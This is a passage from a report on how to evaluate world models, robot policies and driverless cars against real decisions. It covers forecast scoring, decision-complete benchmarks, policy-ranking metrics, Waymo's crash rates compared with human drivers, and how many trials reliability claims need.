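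More parameters should make the problem less severe, since a model with more capacity has to sacrifice less accuracy in one place to gain it in another. But the problem remains as long as the model makes any errors. A tester also can't tell from a lower average error whether the remaining errors are harmless, as the error about the belt was before the warehouse installed the scanner.

### The cost of acting on a forecast

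Forecasts of harmful events are a simpler case because the user has only two options. Suppose a port can either secure its cranes against dangerous wind or leave them unsecured, and the wind is dangerous on 10 of 100 days. Forecaster A gives a probability of 100% on seven days, six of which are dangerous, and 0% on the rest. Forecaster B gives 30% on 25 days, which include all 10 dangerous ones, and 0% on the rest.

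A common measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 and no event as 0. Lower scores are better. Forecaster A is completely wrong on five days, with one false alarm and four missed winds, so its score is 5/100 = 0.050. Forecaster B's score is (10 × 0.7² + 15 × 0.3²)/100 = 0.0625, so A is better by this measure.

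The port pays a cost C whenever it secures the cranes and a loss L whenever a dangerous wind hits unsecured ones. Securing them pays off on average if the probability of a dangerous wind is above C/L. If C is 1 and L is 10, the port should act on any forecast above 10%. With A, it secures the cranes on seven days and suffers four losses, for a total cost of 7 + 40 = 47. With B, it secures them on 25 days and suffers no losses, for a total cost of 25. If C is 5 instead, the threshold rises to 50% and the port ignores all of B's warnings.

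| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.050 | 0.0625 |
| Total cost if protection costs 1 | 47 | 25 |
| Total cost if protection costs 5 | 75 | 100 |

A port with no forecast would pay 100 in either case if it never secured the cranes. B's forecasts are therefore very useful when protection is cheap but worthless when it costs 5.

The two forecasters are equally expensive to follow when protection costs about 2.2. B is cheaper below that price, and A is cheaper from there up to about 8.6. Above 8.6, A's false alarm makes following its warnings more expensive than ignoring the danger. Correcting the stated probabilities to match how often the events occurred would not change the Brier ranking. A's warnings would become 86% and B's 40%, and the scores would improve to about 0.047 for A and 0.060 for B.

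The Brier score is still related to decisions, because it is exactly twice the average avoidable cost per day over all thresholds C/L from 0 to 1. The avoidable cost is the extra cost of using the forecast compared with having perfect foresight, in units of L. The Brier score therefore suits a user who has no idea what protection costs and considers every threshold equally likely. Safety decisions tend to have low thresholds, because the harm costs much more than the precaution, and B is the better forecaster at low thresholds.

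These comparisons assume that the 100 days are typical. If those days were the only evidence, neither ranking would be reliable. The cost difference of 22 when protection is cheap is only about 1.2 standard errors, and the difference in Brier scores is about 0.7 standard errors. Four missed winds account for most of A's cost, and another season might have two or seven. Scoring by cost gives the port a more relevant measure, but doesn't reduce the number of events it has to observe.

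### When evidence settles a decision

In the port example, the user has a forecast of the event that matters. Many benchmarks measure something else, and no choice of threshold can correct for this. Mansouri and Arai (2026) give a formal condition in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*. Let E(s) be the evidence a benchmark records about a system s, and D(s) the right action to take with that system. The benchmark is complete for the decision if there is a rule φ such that

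D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every system s under consideration.

In other words, all systems with the same evidence must warrant the same action. Mansouri and Arai call a group of systems with the same evidence a fiber, and a fiber is mixed if its members warrant different actions.

Suppose two parcel robots each succeed in 490 of 500 picks. In their ten failures, the first drops the parcel, while the second swings its arm into the aisle and strikes people. A warehouse should install the first and refuse the second, but a rule based only on success rate would give the same decision for both. Adding a confidence interval or ranking the robots against 20 others wouldn't help, because any statistic calculated from the success rate will also be identical. The warehouse needs other evidence, such as a record of where the arm went during each failure.

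Physical systems make such pairs easy to construct. In *Physically Viable World Models*, Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) simulate a ball that rolls down a ramp into a tower of blocks. Changing the blocks from wood to steel, while keeping the tower's shape the same, makes it collapse differently. In another test, a robot pours liquids of different viscosity and has to keep the glass tilted for a different length of time for each. They argue that more passive recordings may make predictions look more realistic without revealing mass or viscosity. The robot could find these out by acting, for instance by pouring a little first.

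Read strictly, the condition would block almost every real decision, since a robot with a good record could always have a hidden fault. Mansouri and Arai therefore also give a version that allows for cost. An action is acceptable if, for every system that fits the evidence, it costs at most ε more than the best action for that system. If wrongly installing a robot could cost 1,000 and wrongly refusing one costs 10, the evidence on the two robots supports a refusal once the warehouse accepts an ε of 10.

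Mansouri and Arai tested the idea on public datasets, none of them about robots. In Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests, they used seven laboratory results as the evidence for a decision that depended on an eighth, which shows whether a compound triggers a particular stress response in cells. For 97.9% of the compounds, another compound had the same seven results but a different eighth. Even so, predicting the most common eighth result among compounds with the same seven was wrong for only 1.19% of new compounds, because few compounds trigger the response at all. A comparison with giving every compound the same answer is more informative, and using the seven results still left 85% of the errors made that way.

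The errors were more serious in JARVIS, a materials database. The task was to decide from a model's prediction of a material's formation energy whether its band gap, which affects how it conducts electricity, exceeds one electronvolt. Following the majority among materials with similar predicted energies gave the wrong answer for 20.3% of new materials. Mansouri and Arai compared this with a more cautious rule, which relies on the prediction only when all similar materials in a calibration set fall on the same side of the threshold, and otherwise requires obtaining the band gap itself. This rule reduced the error rate to 0.128%.

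Nearly all of this improvement came from measuring the answer directly, since the cautious rule could decide only 2.46% of cases without a measurement. To find the cost at which measuring breaks even, Mansouri and Arai divide the number of errors avoided by the number of extra measurements. In JARVIS, measuring pays off if one measurement costs less than 20.7% as much as a wrong decision, and in Tox21, only if it costs less than 1.18% as much. These thresholds may be the most useful part of the study because they show when the missing evidence is worth buying.

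The choice of model also changed. Among 15 public JARVIS models, the one with the lowest error on formation energy did not do best under the cautious rule in any of 50 random splits of the data.

The reported share of mixed evidence depends on how finely the evaluator divides the evidence. On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for predicting whether crystals are stable, the median share of settled cases was 0% when each group held about 12,800 materials, because even one exception makes a group mixed. The share rose to 25% when each group held only the ten most similar materials. All of these studies replayed existing data, so they don't show what happened to anyone who used the models.

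An artificial experiment in the same paper shows most directly that scale alone can't settle every decision. Mansouri and Arai created candidates whose performance in use depended partly on a property the benchmark didn't measure. When that property had no influence, predictions with zero benchmark error settled the decision for every candidate. When it had the largest influence they tried, the same zero-error predictions settled the decision for 45.4% of candidates. A larger model may bring the benchmark error closer to zero, but the remaining 54.6% would need a different measurement.

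### The ladder from realistic video to better decisions

For world models, Yu and colleagues arrange the possible kinds of evidence in eight levels, according to how directly each one bears on decisions.

| Level | Question | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Visual plausibility | Does the output look like real video? | Ratings of realism |
| 1. Logged-future prediction | Does it match what happened next in a recording? | Error per pixel |
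| 2. Semantic alignment | Does it show the requested task and objects? | Judgements by a vision-language model |
| 3. Physical plausibility | Do objects stay solid and keep existing when hidden? | Questions about physics |
| 4. Action controllability | Does a different action cause the right change? | Predicted against real paths of objects |
| 5. Outcome fidelity | Does it predict success, failure or reward? | Error in the predicted success rate |
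| 6. Policy ranking | Does it put policies in the right order? | Ranking accuracy |
| 7. Better decisions | Do policies or plans improve when it is used? | Policy lift |

Levels 0 to 3 concern the video or other output itself. Level 4 is the first that requires the model to predict what would happen if a different action were taken. This is hard because recordings show which actions people chose and not what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the operators of the parcel robot gripped heavy parcels harder, and heavy parcels fell more often anyway. Hard grips would then coincide with more drops in the recordings. A model trained on camera images that don't reveal weight may learn that gripping harder causes parcels to fall. It would predict the recordings well, but operators who relied on it would loosen the grip when they should tighten it. To detect this, a tester has to put the same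 parcel back in the same place and try both grips.

The order isn't strict. Yu and colleagues note that compact models such as V-JEPA 2 can be useful for planning (level 7) without producing any pictures (level 0). They also advise against letting a good result on the lower levels make up for a bad one on the higher levels. If a leaderboard needs one number, they suggest multiplying the score by a pass-or-fail gate for each of levels 4, 5 and 6, so that a model that fails any of them gets zero.

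For level 6, let Jᵢ be the real success rate of policy i and Ĵᵢ the rate that the world model predicts. With n policies, the ranking accuracy is

PRA = 1/(n(n − 1)) × Σ 1[(Ĵᵢ − Ĵⱼ)(Jᵢ − Jⱼ) > 0], summed over all i ≠ j.

The bracket is 1 if the model puts policies i and j in the right order and 0 otherwise, so PRA is the share of correctly ordered pairs. The warehouse's three candidates form only three pairs, and a random ranking would get all of them right one time in six. With five candidates, a random ranking would order at least 75% of the pairs correctly about 12% of the time.

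Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure how much worse the chosen policy is than the best one. Suppose the three policies really succeed in 96%, 80% and 79% of picks. One world model swaps the first two, and another swaps the last two. Both have a ranking accuracy of two thirds. If the warehouse follows the first model, it installs the 80% policy and its success rate is 16 percentage points lower than it could have been. If it follows the second, it still installs the best policy. A contract for choosing a policy should therefore also require reporting the difference in real success rate between the best candidate and the one the model selects.

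Level 7 applies when an algorithm uses the world model to produce a new policy, π̂. Yu and colleagues define two quantities:

Lift = J(π̂) − J(π₀)

XGap = Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)

Policy lift is a new policy's real improvement over a baseline policy π₀. The exploitability gap, XGap, is how much the world model overestimates the new policy's performance. If the baseline succeeds in 90% of picks, the world model predicts 99% for the new policy, and the real arm achieves 85% with it, the lift is −5 points and XGap is 14 points.

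A gap between predicted and real success can appear even if the world model's errors are zero on average, because the search tends to select policies that the model overestimates. Suppose the search compares 1,000 policies that all really succeed 90% of the time, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The highest of the 1,000 predictions will be about 96.5% on average, which is 6.5 points too high. With only ten policies, the gap would be about three points.

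A more accurate model would reduce this gap, halving it if the standard deviation fell to one point. But a real model may be nearly perfect except in a few unusual situations where it is far too optimistic. Its average error would then look excellent until a search found those situations, and testing three ordinary policies at level 6 would probably not reveal them.

Yu and colleagues surveyed roughly 40 papers whose world models most plausibly serve decisions and recorded what each paper measured. The most common measures were prediction of recordings (level 1) and final success (level 7), and many papers reported only these two. About a dozen measured how well the model ranked fixed policies. Essentially none reported an exploitability gap. The survey covers only the measures listed in its own tables, and Yu and colleagues say it isn't a full audit, but a few missed appendices would hardly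 change the finding about exploitability gaps.

This distribution of evidence partly reflects which data are easy to get. Video is abundant, but someone has to reset a robot to create matched trials of different actions. Larger datasets of ordinary video are therefore likely to raise scores on the lower levels first. For teams that can't run a full test, Yu and colleagues suggest at least taking the plans that the model scores highest, running them on the real robot, and reporting whether they succeed.

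### Separating the model from its planner

A common objection to scoring decisions is that the result depends on much more than the model. Yu and colleagues concede this about level 7, where a success rate also reflects the planner, the reward model, how far ahead the system looks and the data pipeline. A mediocre world model with a good planner may outscore a better model with a poor planner.

This matters to a developer who wants to know whether a larger world model was worth the money, or to a buyer who plans to replace the planner later. It may not matter to the warehouse operator, who buys the whole system and wants to know whether parcels reach the belt.

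In *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) recommends a matched comparison. The tester runs the system with and without the world model and calculates

ΔJ = J(with the model) − J(reference),

where J is a score on real tasks and never the reward that the model predicts for itself. Everything else should be as similar as possible: how the system proposes actions, what it observes, how it sends commands, its training data and its computing time. This is stricter than policy lift, since the baseline for lift may be an old policy that differs in all of these respects.

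Leaving the model out can still be misleading, because the system then loses both a component and its computation. The Shanghai team therefore suggests replacing the model with a deliberately weak substitute. One substitute predicts that nothing will change, which tests whether looking ahead helps at all. Another receives the proposed actions in shuffled order, which tests whether the system uses the predicted effects of particular actions.

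Suppose the parcel robot proposes 16 grasps and the world model chooses one. The robot succeeds in 96% of picks with the model, 94% when it takes its own first proposal, and 95.5% with shuffled actions. The model appears to add two percentage points, but only half a point seems to depend on its ability to tell one grasp from another. Confirming the two-point difference with the usual 80% power would take about 1,900 picks for each version of the system, and confirming the half-point difference would take about 25,500.

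The Shanghai team warns that a positive average in these comparisons can hide failures on the actions the model is most confident about, and that the substitutes don't by themselves prove why a system improved. A result also holds only for the planner used in the test. The same model may help choose among 16 grasps but do harm when a faster computer lets the planner compare 16,000, because a wider search is more likely to find a grasp that the model wrongly rates highly. The contract should therefore name the planner and limit how many options it may consider.

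### Models with no single decision

Another objection is that a foundation model is supposed to be general. The developer of a weather model can't know whether a buyer will use it to secure cranes or to plan a harvest, so the developer has good reason to aim for accurate predictions overall.

Value equivalence supports this objection up to a point. If a model has to serve every possible policy and every possible value function, only the true model of the environment is good enough, and accuracy is the right target. Lambert and colleagues' experiment with training data close to the expert's path is another reason not to fit a model too narrowly to one use. But no real model is perfect, and two general models with the same average accuracy may have their errors in different places. The buyer has to care where those errors are, even if the developer does not.

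Thorpe and colleagues question whether one general model is the right goal. They propose software that assembles a model for each question from a library of parts, including only the physics that could change the answer. A question about grasping might need contact and friction, and one about pouring might need volume and viscosity. Each model could then be tested for a definite use. But they admit that selecting the parts automatically is the central open problem, so the proposal doesn't yet offer an alternative to testing general models.

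Yu and colleagues ask for decision tests only when developers offer a model for making decisions, such as choosing between robot policies. In those cases, the developers have already named a use to test. Mansouri and Arai similarly want each score to come with the action it is meant to support. A general model would then have many scores, each paired with an action, but no overall pass or fail result.

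Nobody can test a model for every use in advance, but a developer can publish the result of each forecast or trial so that buyers can do their own tests. The port can't tell which forecaster to follow from the two Brier scores alone, but it can calculate its own costs in a few minutes from the 100 daily forecasts and outcomes. So can a user whose protection costs five times as much. Similarly, a warehouse can use a table of the object, action and result in every robot trial to count the failures that matter to it, including any in which the arm entered the aisle. If the developer publishes such records for each new version, buyers can also check whether a larger model has improved their decisions, including decisions the developer doesn't know about.

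## How can records from deployed systems support a fair comparison?

Trial results help buyers before a release. Once a system is in use, its records could show whether it does better than the people or the older model it replaced. Driverless cars are a good case to study because US companies have to report the cars' crashes, and Waymo publishes how far its cars drive.

### What each record measures

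A disengagement happens when a self-driving car's software gives up control during a test or the test driver takes over. For years, companies that tested autonomous cars on California's public roads had to report their disengagements and test miles to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Lin and colleagues point out that the department describes these reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies. Miles per disengagement depends on how cautious the test drivers are and which streets the company chooses, so a company could improve its figure by moving its tests to an emptier suburb. The reports also leave out tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation. California has since changed its reporting rules, which makes it harder to compare years.

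Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which a vehicle's automation was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. Each report has a short narrative and some coded fields, such as the worst injury, but no mileage. The reports therefore help NHTSA find defects but can't show how often a fleet crashes per mile. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives 537 incidents for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Waymo's published totals put its driverless mileage at about 40 million in 2024 and about 120 million in 2025, roughly triple. That suggests a falling rate, but the incident count includes other companies, and NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports in June 2025.

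Only studies that divide crashes by miles can estimate a rate. They need the operator's mileage, a human baseline and a rule for which crashes count on each side. Even then, their results apply only to the places, years and conditions they cover.

### Waymo's cars and human drivers

The most recent independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. It compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The paper is a preprint, submitted to a journal in July.

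The researchers began with 1,692 federal reports from all companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash left 736 with usable narratives. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. The answer was yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Waymo's driverless cars had driven about 50 million miles. The baseline was human drivers in the same urban areas, who were involved in police-reported crashes about 900,000 times over 222 billion miles. Both the Waymo and human figures exclude freeways.

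| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involved a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

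Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower, and the interval is narrow enough to rule out chance. The data provide little evidence about rarer events. The cyclist figure is based on three crashes. Waymo's cars had no fatal crash, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance.

The most recent peer-reviewed study appears to be a 2025 paper by Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues. It covers 56.7 million miles, and Waymo reports that they found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The company's latest update covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Its injury crash rate was 0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). That is an 82% reduction, almost the same as the 81% that Teoh and colleagues found for injuries.

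The close agreement is partly a coincidence. In San Francisco, the human injury crash rate is 7.25 per million miles in Waymo's figures through March 2026, but only 1.27 in the IIHS study. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, which multiplies the rate by about 1.5. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because Waymo weights its baseline towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS baseline covers the whole urban area. The rate for Waymo's own cars is also higher in Waymo's figures (0.70 against 0.31), perhaps because IIHS left out many cases in which someone complained of pain but walked away. For San Francisco, the reduction is therefore 90% by Waymo's method and 76% by the IIHS method.

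### Where comparisons go wrong

Lin and colleagues name five mismatches between operational records and the claims people base on them. Their evaluation contract includes a term to address each mismatch.

A construct mismatch occurs when the measured outcome isn't the capability in the claim, so the contract has to define the capability and justify the outcome chosen to represent it. Teoh and colleagues note that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a fleet safe, since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Injury rates are also hard to compare, because about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 28% of the driverless crashes in one comparison caused an injury, compared with 66% of the human ones. For driverless cars with people inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of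 the gap. Empty cars are a real benefit if the claim is that fewer people get hurt, but they distort the evidence for a claim that the software drives better.

Evaluators create an exposure mismatch when they compare failure counts without stating how much opportunity each system had to fail. The contract must therefore specify a denominator, such as miles or picks. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell. The events and the denominator must also come from the same operations. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but warns that the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California.

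A correct rate can still mislead if the systems work in different conditions, which is a domain mismatch. Take two invented fleets:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Suburbs | 180 crashes in 90 million miles (2.0 per million) | 10 in 10 million (1.0) |
| City centre | 80 in 10 million (8.0) | 180 in 30 million (6.0) |
| Total | 260 in 100 million (2.6) | 190 in 40 million (4.75) |

Fleet B has the lower crash rate in both places. Fleet A has more crashes, and its overall rate is lower only because it does 90% of its driving in the suburbs. With A's mix of miles, B would have 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 6.0 = 1.5 crashes per million miles, compared with A's 2.6.

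The contract must state the conditions to which the claim applies, and the evaluator must compare the system with its baseline under those conditions. The IIHS result remains after adjusting for the mix of cities. Human drivers covering Waymo's miles in each city, at that city's human crash rate, would have had about 190 crashes. Waymo had 64, about two thirds fewer. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, but a similar adjustment for road type isn't possible because nobody has published the mileage by speed limit.

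The way companies record events can also create differences, which Lin and colleagues call a capture mismatch. Waymo reported 372 driverless incidents in the years of the IIHS study. Counting all of them gives about 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate of police-reported crashes, while counting only the 64 police-reportable ones gives about a third of the human rate. The result therefore depends on the threshold for counting an incident. Teoh and colleagues' judgement about what people would report to the police is subjective, although they counted every "maybe" as reportable, which raises Waymo's rate.

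Jang found other problems in the federal reports. When no human is driving, Waymo enters "none" as the operator, but Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. Selecting "none" for 2021 to 2024 therefore returns 455 incidents from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. Towing is also a poor sign of severity, because operators collect any car that can't resume driving by itself. If towing counts as evidence of a serious crash, reversing accidents look ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers, but no such accidents remain if only the other vehicle's tow counts. To avoid these problems, the contract must document how people record and classify events.

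### Who holds the data

The fifth problem is governance, meaning who controls the data and who chooses the comparison. Waymo has the logs, the mileage and the fullest account of each crash, but it benefits from a good result. Outside researchers are more independent but have less information. Even the IIHS study relies on Waymo's own mileage figures, since no federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage and most release little or nothing.

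A modest error in Waymo's mileage would not change the conclusion, because the company would have had to overstate its miles about threefold to hide a crash rate equal to the human one. The choice of what to publish is a more serious concern. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations, playing down unusual cases and traffic jams. Other critics say that comparing new cars with an average human fleet mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

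Some evidence goes against that second criticism. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest generation of cars. But Waymo took part in that study too, with the insurer Swiss Re.

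Lin and colleagues accept operators' involvement because a rigorous evaluation would often be impossible without it. They would require disclosure of who controls the data and the comparison, and they recommend replication by outsiders, external audits and controlled access to private data. Waymo already publishes the identifiers of the federal reports behind its figures, so outsiders can check which crashes it counted. Its mileage is harder to check. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage every month, by location and by whether a human was supervising. They also want one clearly marked main report per crash and limits on how much of a narrative a company may black out.

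Jang compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, so the comparison could include every company that files reports. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 0.12 times for each time they were struck, compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers. Abrupt braking could also lower the ratio by causing a car to be hit more often, but the IIHS data give no sign that Waymo's cars are hit from behind more often per mile than human drivers' cars.

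Teoh and colleagues say that reading the reports by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. Jang used a language model to read them, but its output tended to follow the operators' framing. In 26 crashes, the coded contact points showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Improving the coded fields would help outsiders more than finding a better way to read the companies' written accounts.

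### Shadow mode and staged release

An unreleased model has no deployment record, but developers can start building one by running the model in shadow mode. The new model receives live data and the software records its recommendations, while the old model stays in control. This is cheap and puts nobody at risk. It can show whether the new software crashes, responds too slowly or meets unfamiliar inputs, and it produces a list of situations in which the two models disagree.

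Shadow mode can't show what would have happened if the new model had acted. Suppose the old model brakes for a merging lorry, and the new one would have kept the car's speed. The recording shows the lorry moving into the gap that the old model made. If the car hadn't slowed, the lorry driver might have waited, or the two might have collided. Shadow mode is an open-loop test on new data from the place where the system is deployed, so it also misses errors that build up from one action to the next. These limits hardly matter for hurricane forecasts, because the forecasts don't affect the storm.

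In a staged release, the new model acts, but at first only on a few vehicles, in a small area or under human supervision. The operator extends its use if the results meet conditions set in advance. For example, El Español reports that Waymo plans to begin in Madrid with human drivers who map the streets and specialists who run tests, and may offer a commercial service later.

Early stages of deployment mostly reveal frequent failures. At 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet has about a one in two chance of completing its first million miles without one. At twice that crash rate, the chance is still about one in four. When a human supervisor intervenes, nobody can observe whether a crash would have followed, so supervised miles also leave out some of the evidence.

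An operator with a large fleet can improve the comparison by randomly assigning the old and new models to vehicles. Both models then drive on the same streets in the same weeks, and the same people record their failures. This removes most of the differences in exposure, domain and failure recording that make comparisons with human drivers difficult. The operator still has to choose a relevant outcome, and outsiders have to trust the operator's account of it.

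### When the model changes

Field evidence applies to the version of a system that produced it. Waymo's 271 million miles cover years of software releases, and a much larger driving model would start with no miles of its own. The pooled injury rate also responds slowly to a new model, so it is weak support for El Español's claim that the latest figures prove Waymo's advantage isn't shrinking as the company grows. Suppose a new model doubled the injury rate to 1.34 per million miles and drove 50 million miles, about what Waymo's fleet covers in a quarter. The pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.77, and the reduction relative to human drivers would fall from 82% to 79%.

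Subtracting one published total from the next gives a more current crash rate. Between the March and June updates, Waymo added about 26 injury crashes in 50.7 million miles, or 0.5 per million, compared with 0.71 up to March. The human baseline was also lower for the added miles, at about 3.2 per million instead of 3.9. Either Waymo drove more in places where people crash less, or it revised the baseline, so the recent improvement can't all be credited to the software. A company could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing crashes and miles for each major software release.

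It is still reasonable to reuse some evidence after an update, because a frequently updated system could otherwise never build up a record. Evidence about parts that the update doesn't touch, such as the wear on a gripper, can carry over if the new model uses those parts in the same way. Agreement in shadow mode can justify reusing more. Suppose a new parcel policy proposes practically the same grasp as the old one in 98% of picks, and the old policy drops 1.5% of the parcels in those cases. Even if the new policy dropped every parcel in the other 2%, its drop rate would be 0.98 × 1.5% + 2%, or about 3.5%. The warehouse can then concentrate its trials on the cases where the two disagree. This works because each pick is nearly a separate event, unlike driving, where one different action changes what the car meets afterwards.

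Insurers have a standard way to give old evidence partial weight, called credibility weighting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* applies it to driverless cars whose operating domain changes, and the same idea suits a change of model:

estimated rate = Z × new rate + (1 − Z) × old rate, with Z = n/(n + k).

Here n is the number of miles the new model has driven, and k is the number of new-model miles that the old record is worth as evidence. Suppose the old rate is 0.7 crashes per million miles, and the new model has had 12 crashes in 10 million miles, a rate of 1.2. If k is 20 million, Z is 10/(10 + 20), or one third, and the estimated rate is 0.87. Counting all 270 million old miles in full would give 0.72, which would hide most of the increase.

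The result depends heavily on k, so the operator should set it before seeing the new data. Past updates can help with the choice. If ten earlier releases barely changed the crash rate, a large k is reasonable for the next routine release. But those releases are much weaker evidence about a model with ten times the parameters and a different mix of training data, so k should be small for that model.

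Stanford Law School's commentary on physical AI calls for regression testing (rerunning old tests to check that nothing has broken), renewed validation, and a documented decision that the system remains within its approved conditions after any material change to the model, the hardware or the operating environment. It can be hard to judge which changes are material. The change in prediction method behind Waymo's school-bus violations, for example, may not have seemed to require new trials around buses. A contract could avoid some disputes by specifying in advance what triggers these steps, such as any retraining, a new sensor, a new kind of site, or a rate of disagreement in shadow mode above a set limit. Ando proposes a standard "deployment-evidence card" for reporting this kind of evidence.

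Binding rules mostly deal with the update process. UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in the EU and Japan but not in the United States, requires carmakers to check whether a software update affects anything the authorities approved, and to return to the authorities if it does. US carmakers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval for an update, though they must recall vehicles if the update creates a safety defect. UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, calls for developers to update their written safety argument as the product changes.

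For robots, the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which can be digital. But the definition covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so a robot maker that planned for regular model updates in its original assessment may not need a new one. None of these rules sets a figure for how much of the old field record still counts after an update, so the warehouse and its supplier would have to agree on k themselves.

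## How much testing does a reliable system need, and can simulation supply it?

A new model needs its own trials, however much weight an operator gives to the old record. More reliable models need more trials because they produce fewer failures to count.

### Why better systems cost more to test

Suppose the parcel robot completes n picks without a drop. If its failure rate is p and the picks are independent, the probability of this run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean picks support a claim that the robot drops at most 1% of parcels, and a claim of at most one drop in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean picks. If the robot drops one parcel during the test, supporting the one-in-10,000 claim takes about 47,000 picks.

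Most robotics studies report success rates from far fewer trials, something like 20 to 40, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). A policy that succeeds in 30 out of 30 trials could still fail almost one time in ten.

Comparing two systems also takes many trials. The table shows how many trials each system needs if the new one fails half as often as the old one and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

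| Failure rate, old and new | Trials per system | Expected failures, both systems together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 55 | 41 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 65 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 | 70 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 71 |

The number of failures needed levels off at about 70, but collecting them takes ten times as many trials whenever the failure rate falls tenfold. In a laboratory where each trial takes two minutes, including the reset, the comparison at a 1% failure rate would take more than 300 hours. A developer whose models become more reliable with scale therefore has to run more trials with every generation to detect the same relative improvement.

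These figures optimistically assume that trials are independent. Picks from one session share the lighting, the camera position and often the type of parcel. If a session contains 300 picks and their outcomes have a correlation of only 0.01, then by the standard adjustment they provide about as much information as 75 independent picks.

The classic calculation of this kind comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), published by the research organisation RAND. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same 3/n rule, a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded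 that developers would need other methods besides test driving to establish safety.

Fleets have grown since then. At Waymo's recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, driving 275 million miles would take less than a year and a half, but 8.8 billion would still take more than 40 years. Even the shorter period is too long for a company that wants evidence about one software release before it installs the next.

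### Stopping a test early

A tester who fixes the number of trials in advance wastes some of them when the answer is clear early. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they look significant can avoid this waste, but it makes false positives more likely, because each check is another chance to get one. With ten evenly spaced checks, the probability of a false positive rises from 5% to about 19%.

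Sequential tests allow repeated checks because they use stricter rules for stopping. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a simple version in the 1940s. It would suit a warehouse that wants to install a policy if it drops 5% of parcels but not if it drops 10%. The tester starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.95/0.90 after each success, and halves it after each drop. Each factor is the probability of that outcome at the 5% drop rate divided by its probability at the 10% rate. The policy passes if the score reaches 16 and fails if it falls to 0.21. With these limits, a policy that drops 10% of parcels has about a 5% chance of passing, and one that drops 5% has less than about a 20% chance of failing.

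With these rules, 52 clean picks in a row are enough to pass, and three drops in the first 12 are enough to fail. The test takes roughly 125 picks on average if the true drop rate is 5%, and roughly 75 if it is 10%. A fixed test with similar error rates needs about 180.

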